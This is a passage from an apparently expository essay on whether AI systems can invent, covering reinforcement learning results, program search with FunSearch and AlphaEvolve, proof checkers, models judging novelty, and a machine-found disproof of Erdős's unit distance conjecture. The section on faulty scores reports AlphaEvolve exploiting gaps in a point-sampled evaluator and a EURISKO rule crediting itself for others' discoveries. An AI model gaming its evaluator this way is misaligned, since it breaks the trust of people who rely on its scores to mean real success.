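However, a large *k* can make a weak model look better than it is. The answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of finding the right one in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues read through solutions to some of the hardest problems and, for most of those problems, found at least one solution with sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and on competition mathematics the trained models then stayed ahead at large *k* too.

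Other experiments suggest that training has to be long enough, or build up from easier skills, to give a model new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of task that the starting model had failed in every attempt. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) first taught a model some made-up operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying one operation to the result of another. The model then solved longer chains of operations than it had practised, while a model that only imitated correct solutions hardly improved on these longer chains.

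The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model has done at least once. If a model finds a solution once in a million attempts and training allows only a thousand, there is almost certainly nothing to reward. But if the model first masters easier problems, and the harder solution combines what it learned there, the odds may rise enough for training to work. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. For invention, a model that finds something once in ten attempts is far more useful than one that finds it once in a million, whether or not anybody calls the ability new. But the loss of problem B also matters, because an inventor often needs the approach that looked unpromising.

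### Novelty against usefulness

Pushing a model towards unlikely ideas can make its output less familiar, but such ideas are often worse. To study this, Schapiro and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their paper, built an artificial network of concepts joined by labelled links. They trained small language models on the separate links, then asked for a path from one concept to another that used certain labels and avoided others. The novelty of a path is α*h* + β*S*, where *h* is its number of links, *S* is the average rarity of their labels, and α and β are fixed weightings. Its usefulness grows with the number of conditions it meets, but drops to zero if it breaks one. They multiply novelty by usefulness to score creativity, which is also a product in Simonton's formula.

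Larger models did better, and each size had a best number of layers. As the researchers added conditions, the models failed more often by breaking one and less often by giving unoriginal paths. Schapiro and colleagues report that the trade-off between novelty and usefulness persisted at every size, from 1 million to 100 million weights. They think this may explain why research ideas from language models often look original but prove impractical, and it makes them doubt the long-term creative potential of such models in their present form.

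That is a long way to extrapolate from models far smaller than those people use. Some of the trade-off also follows from the set-up, which counts longer paths as more novel. Every extra link is another chance of a mistake, so better recall would reduce the penalty for longer paths. A model that recalls each link correctly 95 per cent of the time gets a three-link path right 86 per cent of the time, but a ten-link path only 60 per cent.

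However, the same tendency appears in full-sized models. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's weights to make its answers more novel, and tests it by asking for unusual uses of everyday objects. Even before the adjustment, answers that people rated more original tended to get lower ratings for usefulness (a correlation of −0.49). *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) had groups of models discuss their ideas. In groups that mixed three different models, three of the four discussion formats raised novelty and lowered usefulness, and the fourth lowered novelty. *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* derives a limit of this kind for combinational creativity in general, so it would apply to people too.

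A limit does not necessarily constrain a system that is still far from it. When copies of GPT-4.1 improved ideas in repeated rounds of discussion, the ideas became much more novel with little loss of usefulness. The average quality of ideas also matters less if somebody can easily pick out the best ones. In that case, a generator that produces mostly poor ideas and occasional excellent ones is better for invention than one whose ideas are all decent.

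The 2026 revision by Schapiro and colleagues also shows where combining ideas tends to go wrong. To blend two things, a model must first name an abstract pattern that both share. The models did this in only 43 per cent of cases on average, but once they had a valid pattern, they described a coherent new concept 97 per cent of the time. Given photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed, as the shared pattern, a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange. That fits bread but not leaves, because gas exchange does not make a leaf's air spaces. The 75 people who took the test did worse, at 13 per cent, though they were members of the public recruited online, not scientists.

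### Searching where researchers are unlikely to look

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested how reading papers affects the ideas a model generates, using 45,000 machine-learning ideas from ten models. Each model received either a topic alone or the topic with eight recent papers selected by one of five methods. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 6 to 18 per cent less varied than ideas based on the topic alone. Pooling ideas from different sets of papers gave 10 to 18 per cent more variety for four of the five methods. The average quality and novelty of single ideas changed little. Reading a set of papers thus shifts a model's ideas but narrows their range, so somebody who wants variety has to keep changing the papers.

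Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, go further and don't let the language model choose which ideas to combine. They broke 16,068 papers about language models down into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training method or a way of testing. One small network learned which blocks tend to occur together in a paper, to measure whether a combination is coherent. A second learned which blocks tend to belong to the same researcher, to measure whether any existing group is in a position to think of the combination. They scored all 3,353,896 combinations of three blocks and kept 300 that were coherent but that nobody seemed likely to propose. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote each one up as a research idea.

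For comparison, Claude and Gemini each chose 300 combinations from the same list. Artiles and colleagues measured variety with a score that runs from 1, if all 300 ideas are the same, to 300, if no two have anything in common. Claude scored 56.5 when it made each choice in a separate conversation and 197.9 when it could see its earlier choices. The new method scored 225.2. Much of the sameness therefore comes from asking a model the same question repeatedly without showing it its earlier answers, which is easy to fix.

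Ten expert raters gave the new method's ideas and Claude's the same average score, 4.03. Combinations drawn at random scored 3.75, slightly more than the 3.68 for Gemini's choices. Ten ideas per method are too few to tell whether these scores reflect a good choice of ingredients or Claude's ability to make any three sound sensible. The random ideas did clearly worse when an automated system ran experiments on the ideas and another model compared the reports.

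A test against later papers is more convincing. Using only papers from before 2025, Artiles and colleagues ranked 1,143,135 combinations and checked which ones appeared in 2025 papers. Of the 2,424 that did, 762 were in the top 10,000, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Nearly all of the 762 combinations had already appeared in some earlier paper, and only 29 were wholly new. Giving some weight to how unlikely researchers were to think of a combination raised the number of wholly new ones to 40 but cut the total to 453, and a very heavy weight left none. One year may be too short for a field to reach ideas its researchers are unlikely to think of. The method is also designed only to recombine building blocks already in the literature, so it cannot produce a missing one.

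### Withholding knowledge

In two recent experiments, researchers tried to get less familiar ideas from models by giving them less information. In the first, *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026), Xu, Zou and colleagues asked five models for methods to solve 12 scientific tasks, such as finding genes whose activity forms a spatial pattern in tissue. They gave each model only a vague summary of the task when it proposed a method, and the full description later, when it had to write the program. They scored each proposal by how rarely the same model came up with it, how well it worked, and how hard its success would have been to predict.

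With the vague summary, the score for being hard to predict rose from 0.61 to 0.71 and the score for rarity from 0.93 to 0.96. Rarity here means only that the model seldom repeats an idea, so a high score does not mean the idea is new to the world. The best proposals also worked slightly better with the vague summary (0.57 against 0.52), but that difference is about the size of the margin of error. Human experts also judged the proposals less obvious than those from a rival method that asks for analogies. One program for the gene task borrowed a technique that chemists use to trace the path of a reaction. It scored 0.918, against 0.853 for the best existing method, although the system that found it also used a trained filter to choose which proposals to test.

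In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) removed knowledge of a chosen topic from the model itself. They hoped to imitate newcomers to a field, who sometimes see things that experts have stopped looking for. For a model with about a billion weights, they deleted every training text that mentioned the topic and trained the model from scratch. This was too expensive for a model with 7 billion weights, so they used networks' tendency to forget, which developers normally try to avoid. They kept training the finished model on examples without the topic until it did badly on questions about it. The four topics were dental hygiene, vaccination, neuroevolution (designing neural networks by simulated evolution) and backpropagation (the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights).

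Each ignorant model then suggested solutions to problems in the field left out of its training, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a mentor, turned the suggestions into practical proposals. When asked for a way to clean teeth, the ordinary small model suggested a floss holder or a toothbrush with Bluetooth. The small model trained without dental care suggested a "tongue stone", which the user pushes around the mouth with the tongue. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the ignorant models' ideas as more novel than the ordinary models' on dental hygiene at both sizes, and on vaccination and neuroevolution at the larger size. The small ignorant model's dental ideas were less feasible than the ordinary model's at first, but the mentor's revisions removed the difference. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it had never heard of the topic did not work nearly as well.

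Ignorance did not help when the subject was too hard for the model. The small model gained nothing on neuroevolution, and the larger one gained nothing on backpropagation. D'Ambrosio and colleagues expect bigger models to benefit more widely, but nobody has yet tested this by making a leading model ignorant of one field. Their evidence on quality comes from an AI judge reading proposals, and nobody has built a tongue stone. The mentor needed strict instructions to keep to the idea it received. Without them, it replaced the odd suggestions with more conventional ones of its own.

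## How machines tell good ideas from bad

A machine that produces mostly poor ideas is still useful if something can pick out the good ones. For some problems an ordinary computer program can do this, because the answers are easy to check even though they are hard to find. For example, it is hard to plan a delivery round that visits 200 towns in under 5,000 kilometres, but a program can easily add up the distances in a proposed plan. For most problems no such program exists, so the machine has to judge the ideas itself, which it does much less well.

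### Evolving programs by their scores

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any answer. FunSearch then runs a loop:

1. Store the starting program with its score.
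2. Pick two programs from the store, favouring high scores and short code.
3. Show both to a language model and ask for a new version.
4. Run the new program and score its answer.
5. If the program runs and its answer obeys the rules of the problem, add it to the store. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2.

In step 3, FunSearch labels the weaker program version 0 and the stronger one version 1, then adds an empty heading for version 2. The model writes version 2, which is occasionally better than both. Most attempts fail, but running a bad program takes little compute. The evaluator also guards against hallucination, since a wrong answer gets a low score however plausible it looks.

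FunSearch keeps its search varied by dividing its stored programs into separate "islands". Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island.

One of FunSearch's test problems was to find the largest possible cap set, a selection of points from a grid in which no three lie on a line. The grid has three positions in each dimension, and lines that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, too many to try every selection. FunSearch evolved a short function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. After about a million samples from the language model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points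 in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large.

People contributed to a related result on how fast the largest cap sets grow with each added dimension. FunSearch first raised the proven lower bound on this growth factor from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it, and restricted FunSearch to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The true value could still be as high as 2.756.

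FunSearch also found a practical rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. On one test with 100,000 items, this rule used 3.79 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per cent more. FunSearch's rule uses a nearly full bin only if the item fits very tightly, which avoids leaving small gaps that are unlikely to be filled.

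Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in 2025. It can change hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch changed one function of up to 20 lines, and it needs only thousands of samples. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They usually asked it for a program that searches for an answer, ran that program for a fixed time such as 100 seconds, and scored the best answer it found. One slow call to a language model could then start a low-compute search through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of the problems and improved on it in several.

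### Forty-eight multiplications instead of forty-nine

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply two 2-by-2 matrices *A* and *B*, the usual method takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the result is a sum of two products. For example, the top right entry is *c*₁₂ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven:

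*m*₁ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂), *m*₂ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂, *m*₃ = (*a*₂₁ + *a*₂₂)*b*₁₁, *m*₄ = (*a*₁₂ − *a*₂₂)(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₂), *m*₅ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂), *m*₆ = *a*₂₂(*b*₂₁ − *b*₁₁), *m*₇ = (*a*₂₁ − *a*₁₁)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₁₂)

Additions and subtractions then give all four entries:

*c*₁₁ = *m*₅ + *m*₄ − *m*₂ + *m*₆, *c*₁₂ = *m*₁ + *m*₂, *c*₂₁ = *m*₃ + *m*₆, *c*₂₂ = *m*₅ + *m*₇ + *m*₁ − *m*₃

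Multiplying out *m*₁ + *m*₂ gives *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ − *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. The middle terms cancel and leave the correct *c*₁₂. A computer can check any proposed method in the same way and reject any that is wrong.

A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies the blocks with seven block products, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, so it takes 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the usual method. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 by evolving a program that searches for such methods. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it tried 54 matrix sizes, matching the best known count for 38 and lowering it for 14.

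The saving grows when the method is applied recursively, with each entry standing for a smaller matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has six such levels, so the number of multiplications falls by about 12 per cent, from 49⁶ to 48⁶. The method doesn't help with a single pair of 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers. The version with the fewest operations in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) needs 204 other operations, mostly additions, on top of the 48 multiplications, while the usual method needs only 64 multiplications and 48 additions.

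AlphaEvolve's method was a modest improvement, and it also required complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, made the method more useful by removing this requirement with a change of coordinates. They also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been first.

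### What program search achieves in 2026

Researchers now use AlphaEvolve on problems where each trial takes a lot of computing. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) deals with ω, the exponent for how the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that takes about five hours on a graphics processor to compute an upper bound on ω, and the changes lowered the bound. A separate program then recomputed everything in exact fractions, so that rounding errors could not make the bound look lower than it was.

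Mathematicians have also used the system to gather examples. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) reports AlphaEvolve data supporting two conjectures, but notes that a mathematician's earlier work gave better bounds for one of the two families of structures. In *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, Google, which developed the system, claims that it has also improved error correction in DNA sequencing, made disaster predictions more accurate, and stabilised power grids in simulation.

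A high final score does not show how inventive a search was. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) records 121 runs of four other systems of this type, on mathematical constructions and programming contests. The most common change was to adjust a number already in the program. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

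Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numbers, using a standard method with 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, the result equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of the apparent progress late in the runs could therefore have come from a much simpler procedure. Their runs lasted only 100 rounds, so the finding may not hold for AlphaEvolve's longer searches.

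### When the score is faulty

A search maximises the score it receives, whether or not the score measures what its designer wanted. Suppose a curve must never fall below zero, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The curve cos(20π*x*) equals 1 at each of these points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes despite breaking the rule. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited such gaps when they replaced a condition on a whole function with checks at separate points. Forty years earlier, one of the rules in Lenat's EURISKO had similarly assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries.

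Even a rare fault in an evaluator matters when a machine proposes many candidates. If 100 of a million candidates work, and the evaluator passes all of those but also one in a thousand of the bad ones, about 1,100 candidates pass and roughly 1,000 of them are worthless. An evolutionary search makes this worse because it makes new candidates from the ones that passed, which produces more that exploit the same fault.

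A score can also be correct but too narrow. In the programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues compared each search's public score with its results on hidden test cases. Two of the four systems did worse on the hidden cases for at least 30 per cent of the problems, even as their public scores rose. In one contest the hidden rating fell by 1,610 points. The usual remedy is to withhold some test cases from the search, but this works only if somebody knows what the tests should measure.

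### What a proof checker can settle

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. The user states a theorem and gives a proof, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. The kernel applies the same check however the proof was produced, so even if a language model guesses wildly, Lean will reject every invalid proof.

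Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its writer meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If the writer leaves out "above two", a machine can "refute" the conjecture by showing that 2 is not the sum of two primes, and Lean will correctly accept the refutation. People therefore still have to read the statement, though they can skip the proof.

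A proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof. It rejects a proof with one bad step just as it rejects a page of nonsense, so its output doesn't show whether a search is getting closer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch for this reason.

Some mathematics is also too advanced for the tools around Lean. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, it found a construction that uses 697 of the 2,197 points when the grid is 13 points wide. A second Google system, Deep Think, proved a formula for the construction's size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof relied on the theory of elliptic curves, which was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

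Most importantly for invention, a checker cannot determine whether a result matters. Lean accepts 17 + 25 = 42 as well as theorems that took centuries to prove, so a system rewarded for every correct theorem could produce nothing but simple sums. So far, people have mostly decided what is worth proving. For example, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collects unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. It also lists recent problems that AI models have solved, and mathematicians had already posed most of them.

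### Rewarding what is interesting

Some researchers have tried to turn interest itself into a score. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley did this in 2008 with *novelty search*, which ignores the goal and keeps whatever behaves differently from everything tried so far. The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ distance(*x*, *n*ᵢ)

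where *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the most similar behaviours among earlier and current candidates. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be the place where it stops. If the three nearest earlier stopping places are 1, 2 and 6 metres away, its novelty is 3.

Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search, which rewards robots for stopping in new places, could beat a search that rewards them for stopping near the exit of a maze. When the maze has a dead end close to the exit, the ordinary search fills the dead end with robots and stays there, because the way out first leads further from the exit. Novelty search soon runs out of new places in the dead end and explores elsewhere. But a person had to choose stopping places as the measure of novelty. Among all possible scientific ideas, almost all are different from what came before, and most are worthless.

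Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has studied artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, proposed rewarding a learner for getting better at compressing what it has seen. To compress data is to describe it in fewer bits, which is possible only if the data contain a pattern. The reward at time *t* + 1 is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*p*ₜ, *h*) − *C*(*p*ₜ₊₁, *h*)

where *h* is everything observed up to that time, *p*ₜ is the learner's old way of compressing it, *p*ₜ₊₁ is the improved way, and *C* is the number of bits the description takes, including the description of any rule it uses.

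Suppose a learner has 1,000 measurements of falling stones, stored at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits, and discovers that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. If the rule takes 500 bits and the small error in each measurement takes 2 bits, the description shrinks to 2,500 bits, and the reward is the 17,500 bits saved. Similar measurements bring no further reward, because the learner already has the rule. Random noise brings no reward either, because no rule shortens it. This is an advantage over novelty search, which can reward every new burst of noise as novel.

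Schmidhuber's formula captures the value scientists place on explaining a lot with a little. It could also reward replacing two theories with a single shorter one when both already fit the data, whereas a system that only reduces prediction errors would gain little from the change. FunSearch similarly has a mild preference for short programs, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues think partly explains why people could read and learn from them.

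Compression is a good sign that a learner has understood something, but a poor guide to whether it was worth understanding. The formula measures progress for one learner, so rediscovering a law that everybody else knows scores as high as discovering a new one. It also rewards any pattern, so a machine could spend years on the regularities in old bus timetables.

### Judgement as a guide to evidence

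People choose what to investigate by their sense of what is plausible and important. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* contrasts this judgement with new evidence from outside sources, such as experiments and proof checkers. Byrnes claims that judgement guides the search for evidence, and compares evidence to fuel and judgement to the engine and steering wheel.

Byrnes uses this claim against the view that counting an AI's experiments and training runs could measure how far it has gone beyond human knowledge. He thinks the count would miss most of what matters, because a researcher with good judgement sometimes needs no new experiment. In his own field, neuroscience, he often finds the data he needs in published papers whose authors analysed it poorly.

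Byrnes himself raises the objection that the fields that rely most on judgement, such as moral philosophy and economics, seem to have made little progress. He replies that it is partly true but far too strong. The objection suggests that judgement goes wrong when evidence rarely corrects it, but to refute Byrnes it would have to show that evidence is enough without judgement.

The AlphaEvolve experiments support Byrnes, even though they used outside evaluators. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, and it found only fairly large ones. They then told it how small a set was possible, without saying how to build one, and it soon found much smaller sets and eventually matched that size. The evaluator was the same both times, but the hint changed where AlphaEvolve looked. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better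 when an expert in the problem used it.

Cheap trials can make up for some lack of judgement. Georgiev and colleagues found that, on an easier problem, many runs with a small model beat the best published bound for a few dollars, but the small model failed to find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Judgement therefore matters most when a problem is hard, or when each trial is a clinical study instead of a second of computing.

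### Language models as judges of novelty

Many people would reply that language models already have such judgement, because a model working through a problem often writes something like "wait, that can't be right" and changes course. Byrnes accepts that this shows some discernment, although the corrections did not last in the models he knew. Also, the mistakes a model catches often contradict something in front of it, such as an error message, whereas deciding whether an idea is new or important means comparing it with a whole field.

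Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, directly tested how well models judge novelty. They took 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023. Expert reviewers had rated each paper's novelty, and Schopf and Färber converted these ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). For each idea, the models read a summary and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, then rated the idea's novelty and gave reasons.

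*Macro-F1* measures how well each model's ratings matched the reviewers'. For each of the five possible ratings, it combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with the share of ideas deserving that rating that the model identified. It then averages the five results, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. A perfect judge would score 100. GPT-5 scored highest of the seven models, at 17.2, and no model correctly identified any of the ideas that reviewers had rated "not novel". Most of the models' ratings were 3 or 4.

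These results look even worse when compared with simple baselines. Picking ratings at random would score about 18.5, given the mix of ratings in the 277 test ideas. GPT-5's ratings were wrong by 0.93 points on average, while always answering 3 would give an average error of only 0.86. Yet the models' reasons were good. GPT-5's explanations included about 90 per cent of the points reviewers had made about what was already known, and 86 per cent of those about what was new.

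Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) repeated the test in *Think-Probe-Respond* with six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best score was 17.1, so newer models were no better. They suspected that the models recognised more than their ratings showed. To test this, they had openly available models think about an idea, then trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the reviewers' rating from the numbers inside the network at the end of that thinking. The classifier beat the best other method by 22.3 per cent on average, and its highest score was 25.2.

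So some of the poor performance comes from a tendency to give safe, middling answers, which better training might remove. But 25.2 is still low, which suggests that this tendency is only part of the problem. The reviewers' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because people find novelty hard to judge too. Schopf and Färber had to discard nearly half of the original 6,410 papers because reviewers' ratings differed by more than one point. However, the reviewers read the full papers, while the models were given only summaries. Stronger models than those in either test have since appeared.

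For invention, the kind of mistake a judge makes matters more than its average score. If a generator keeps producing familiar ideas, a judge that rarely classifies ideas as old will pass most of them on to whoever runs the experiments.

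## Machine discoveries in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence on machine invention because novelty is easier to judge there than in other fields. If specialists have failed for decades to solve a problem, a correct solution is almost certainly new to the world, and experts or a proof checker can verify it.

Claims that a machine has solved an open problem can be mistaken. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had only found ten existing papers containing the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

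Contest results are also weak evidence of discovery, since people already know the answers. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* reports that Google DeepMind's specialised systems scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and that language models from Google and OpenAI scored 35 in 2025. Several models reportedly scored a perfect 42 in 2026, but the organisers did not certify that result.

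First Proof, a February 2026 challenge, came closer to research. Eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own work and kept the solutions unpublished. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least two of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI thought at least six proofs from an unreleased model were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of them.

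### Erdős's unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, since most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

A finer grid has more pairs of points exactly one unit apart. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, each point well inside the grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly one unit. Four of them are five steps away along a row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is the same distance because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6*n* pairs. With a spacing of 1/√325, each point well inside the grid has 24 such partners, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways (1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15²), and the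 total rises to about 12*n*.

Larger grids allow even better spacings, but the gain is slow. Erdős showed that grids can produce *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* pairs, where *C* is a constant. This exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement, and most specialists agreed. To refute the conjecture, someone had to find ever larger arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, for some fixed δ above zero.

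On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

### How the counterexample works

A grid point with coordinates *a* and *b* can stand for the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős's grid then becomes a number system, in which whole numbers of this kind can be added, multiplied and factorised much like ordinary ones. The model replaced it with larger systems, called number fields, that contain the roots of more complicated equations. In outline, the construction has four steps:

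1. Take a number field in which each number corresponds to a list of *f* complex numbers, and so to a point in a space made of *f* planes. Its whole numbers, suitably scaled, form a regular lattice in that space.
2. Find many lattice points whose distance from zero is exactly 1 in every one of the *f* planes. Call these the unit steps.
3. Take all lattice points in a bounded region. Adding a unit step to one of them often leads to another point in the region, exactly one unit away in each plane.
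4. Keep one plane and discard the rest. Different points stay different, so the result is a flat set of points with all those unit distances.

If the set has at most *A*ᶠ points and at least *B*ᶠ pairs, with *B* larger than *A*, then the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power log *B*/log *A*. For *A* = 100 and *B* = 110, the exponent is about 1.02 and stays there however large *f* becomes, which Erdős thought impossible.

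The hard part is to keep *A* and *B* fixed, with *B* larger than *A*, while *f* grows. The model did this using infinite class field towers, which are sequences of ever larger number fields in which certain quantities stay bounded. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that such towers exist.

The gain is tiny. The nine mathematicians' version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of them, Will Sawin, raised it to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Even then, according to ScienceAlert, the new arrangement beats the grid only when the number of points has about two million digits, so nobody would have found it by drawing dots.

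### How much people did

OpenAI's staff chose the problem from a collection of Erdős problems they were using to test a general-purpose model. Alon and colleagues say that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the exposition with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knows class field towers well, to check the argument, and he soon concluded that it was correct.

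The mathematicians then simplified the model's argument. The model had used many prime numbers, but Sawin saw that one is enough. Alon and colleagues call that part of the original argument unnecessarily subtle.

Computers have since checked it too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in the proof language Lean that assumes only two older theorems without proof. Its authors compared the statements of those two with the original sources by hand. A separate Lean version of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two theorems. Few of the later machine results have been checked as thoroughly by both people and computers.

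*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second system, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution after 15 rounds of exploration. However, the people who ran it already knew that the conjecture was false, which gave them a reason to persist that OpenAI's staff did not have.

### How original it was

The main techniques were already known. Mathematicians had used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had published a similar way of finding the special numbers. But those codes and packings are in high-dimensional spaces, where a high-dimensional lattice is an obvious choice. The model's new step was to let the lattice's dimension grow without limit for a problem about the flat plane.

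Experts had a good reason not to take that step. Sawin explains that taking more and more points from any single number field always gives Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample. He considered fields of growing size but found the prospect "very scary", because such calculations take a long time and often fail.

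The mathematicians disagree about how much credit this deserves. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning, most of which went into attempts at a counterexample, and credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Litt calls the counterexample the first result from an autonomous AI that he finds exciting in itself.

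Timothy Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics), at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

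Gowers also suggests a way to measure such differences. A proof's difficulty is roughly the length of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. An expert can replace a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers puts the difficulty at something like 2ᵏ + *t*, where *t* is the time needed to finish the proof with the right hint. Replacing ten bits of hints requires at most 1,024 tries, which a machine can easily make, but replacing forty bits can require about a trillion.

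He thinks the list of hints for the unit distance problem would be fairly short: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's construction, and try number fields of increasing size. He suspects that Guth and Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances would need a much longer one.

The most useful idea in the discussion is to measure how many bits of hints an expert would need to find a proof, because this quantifies the complaint that machines only recombine known ideas. The unit distance disproof is a recombination that experts could have found with a short list of hints. They had missed it for decades, mostly because they believed Erdős. Patience and wide reading can help a machine a lot with such proofs, but to find one that needs forty bits of hints, it would also have to guess well. Gowers doesn't expect this limit to last. In May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems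 that nobody could explain away as easier than expected.

Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

### The Jacobian conjecture

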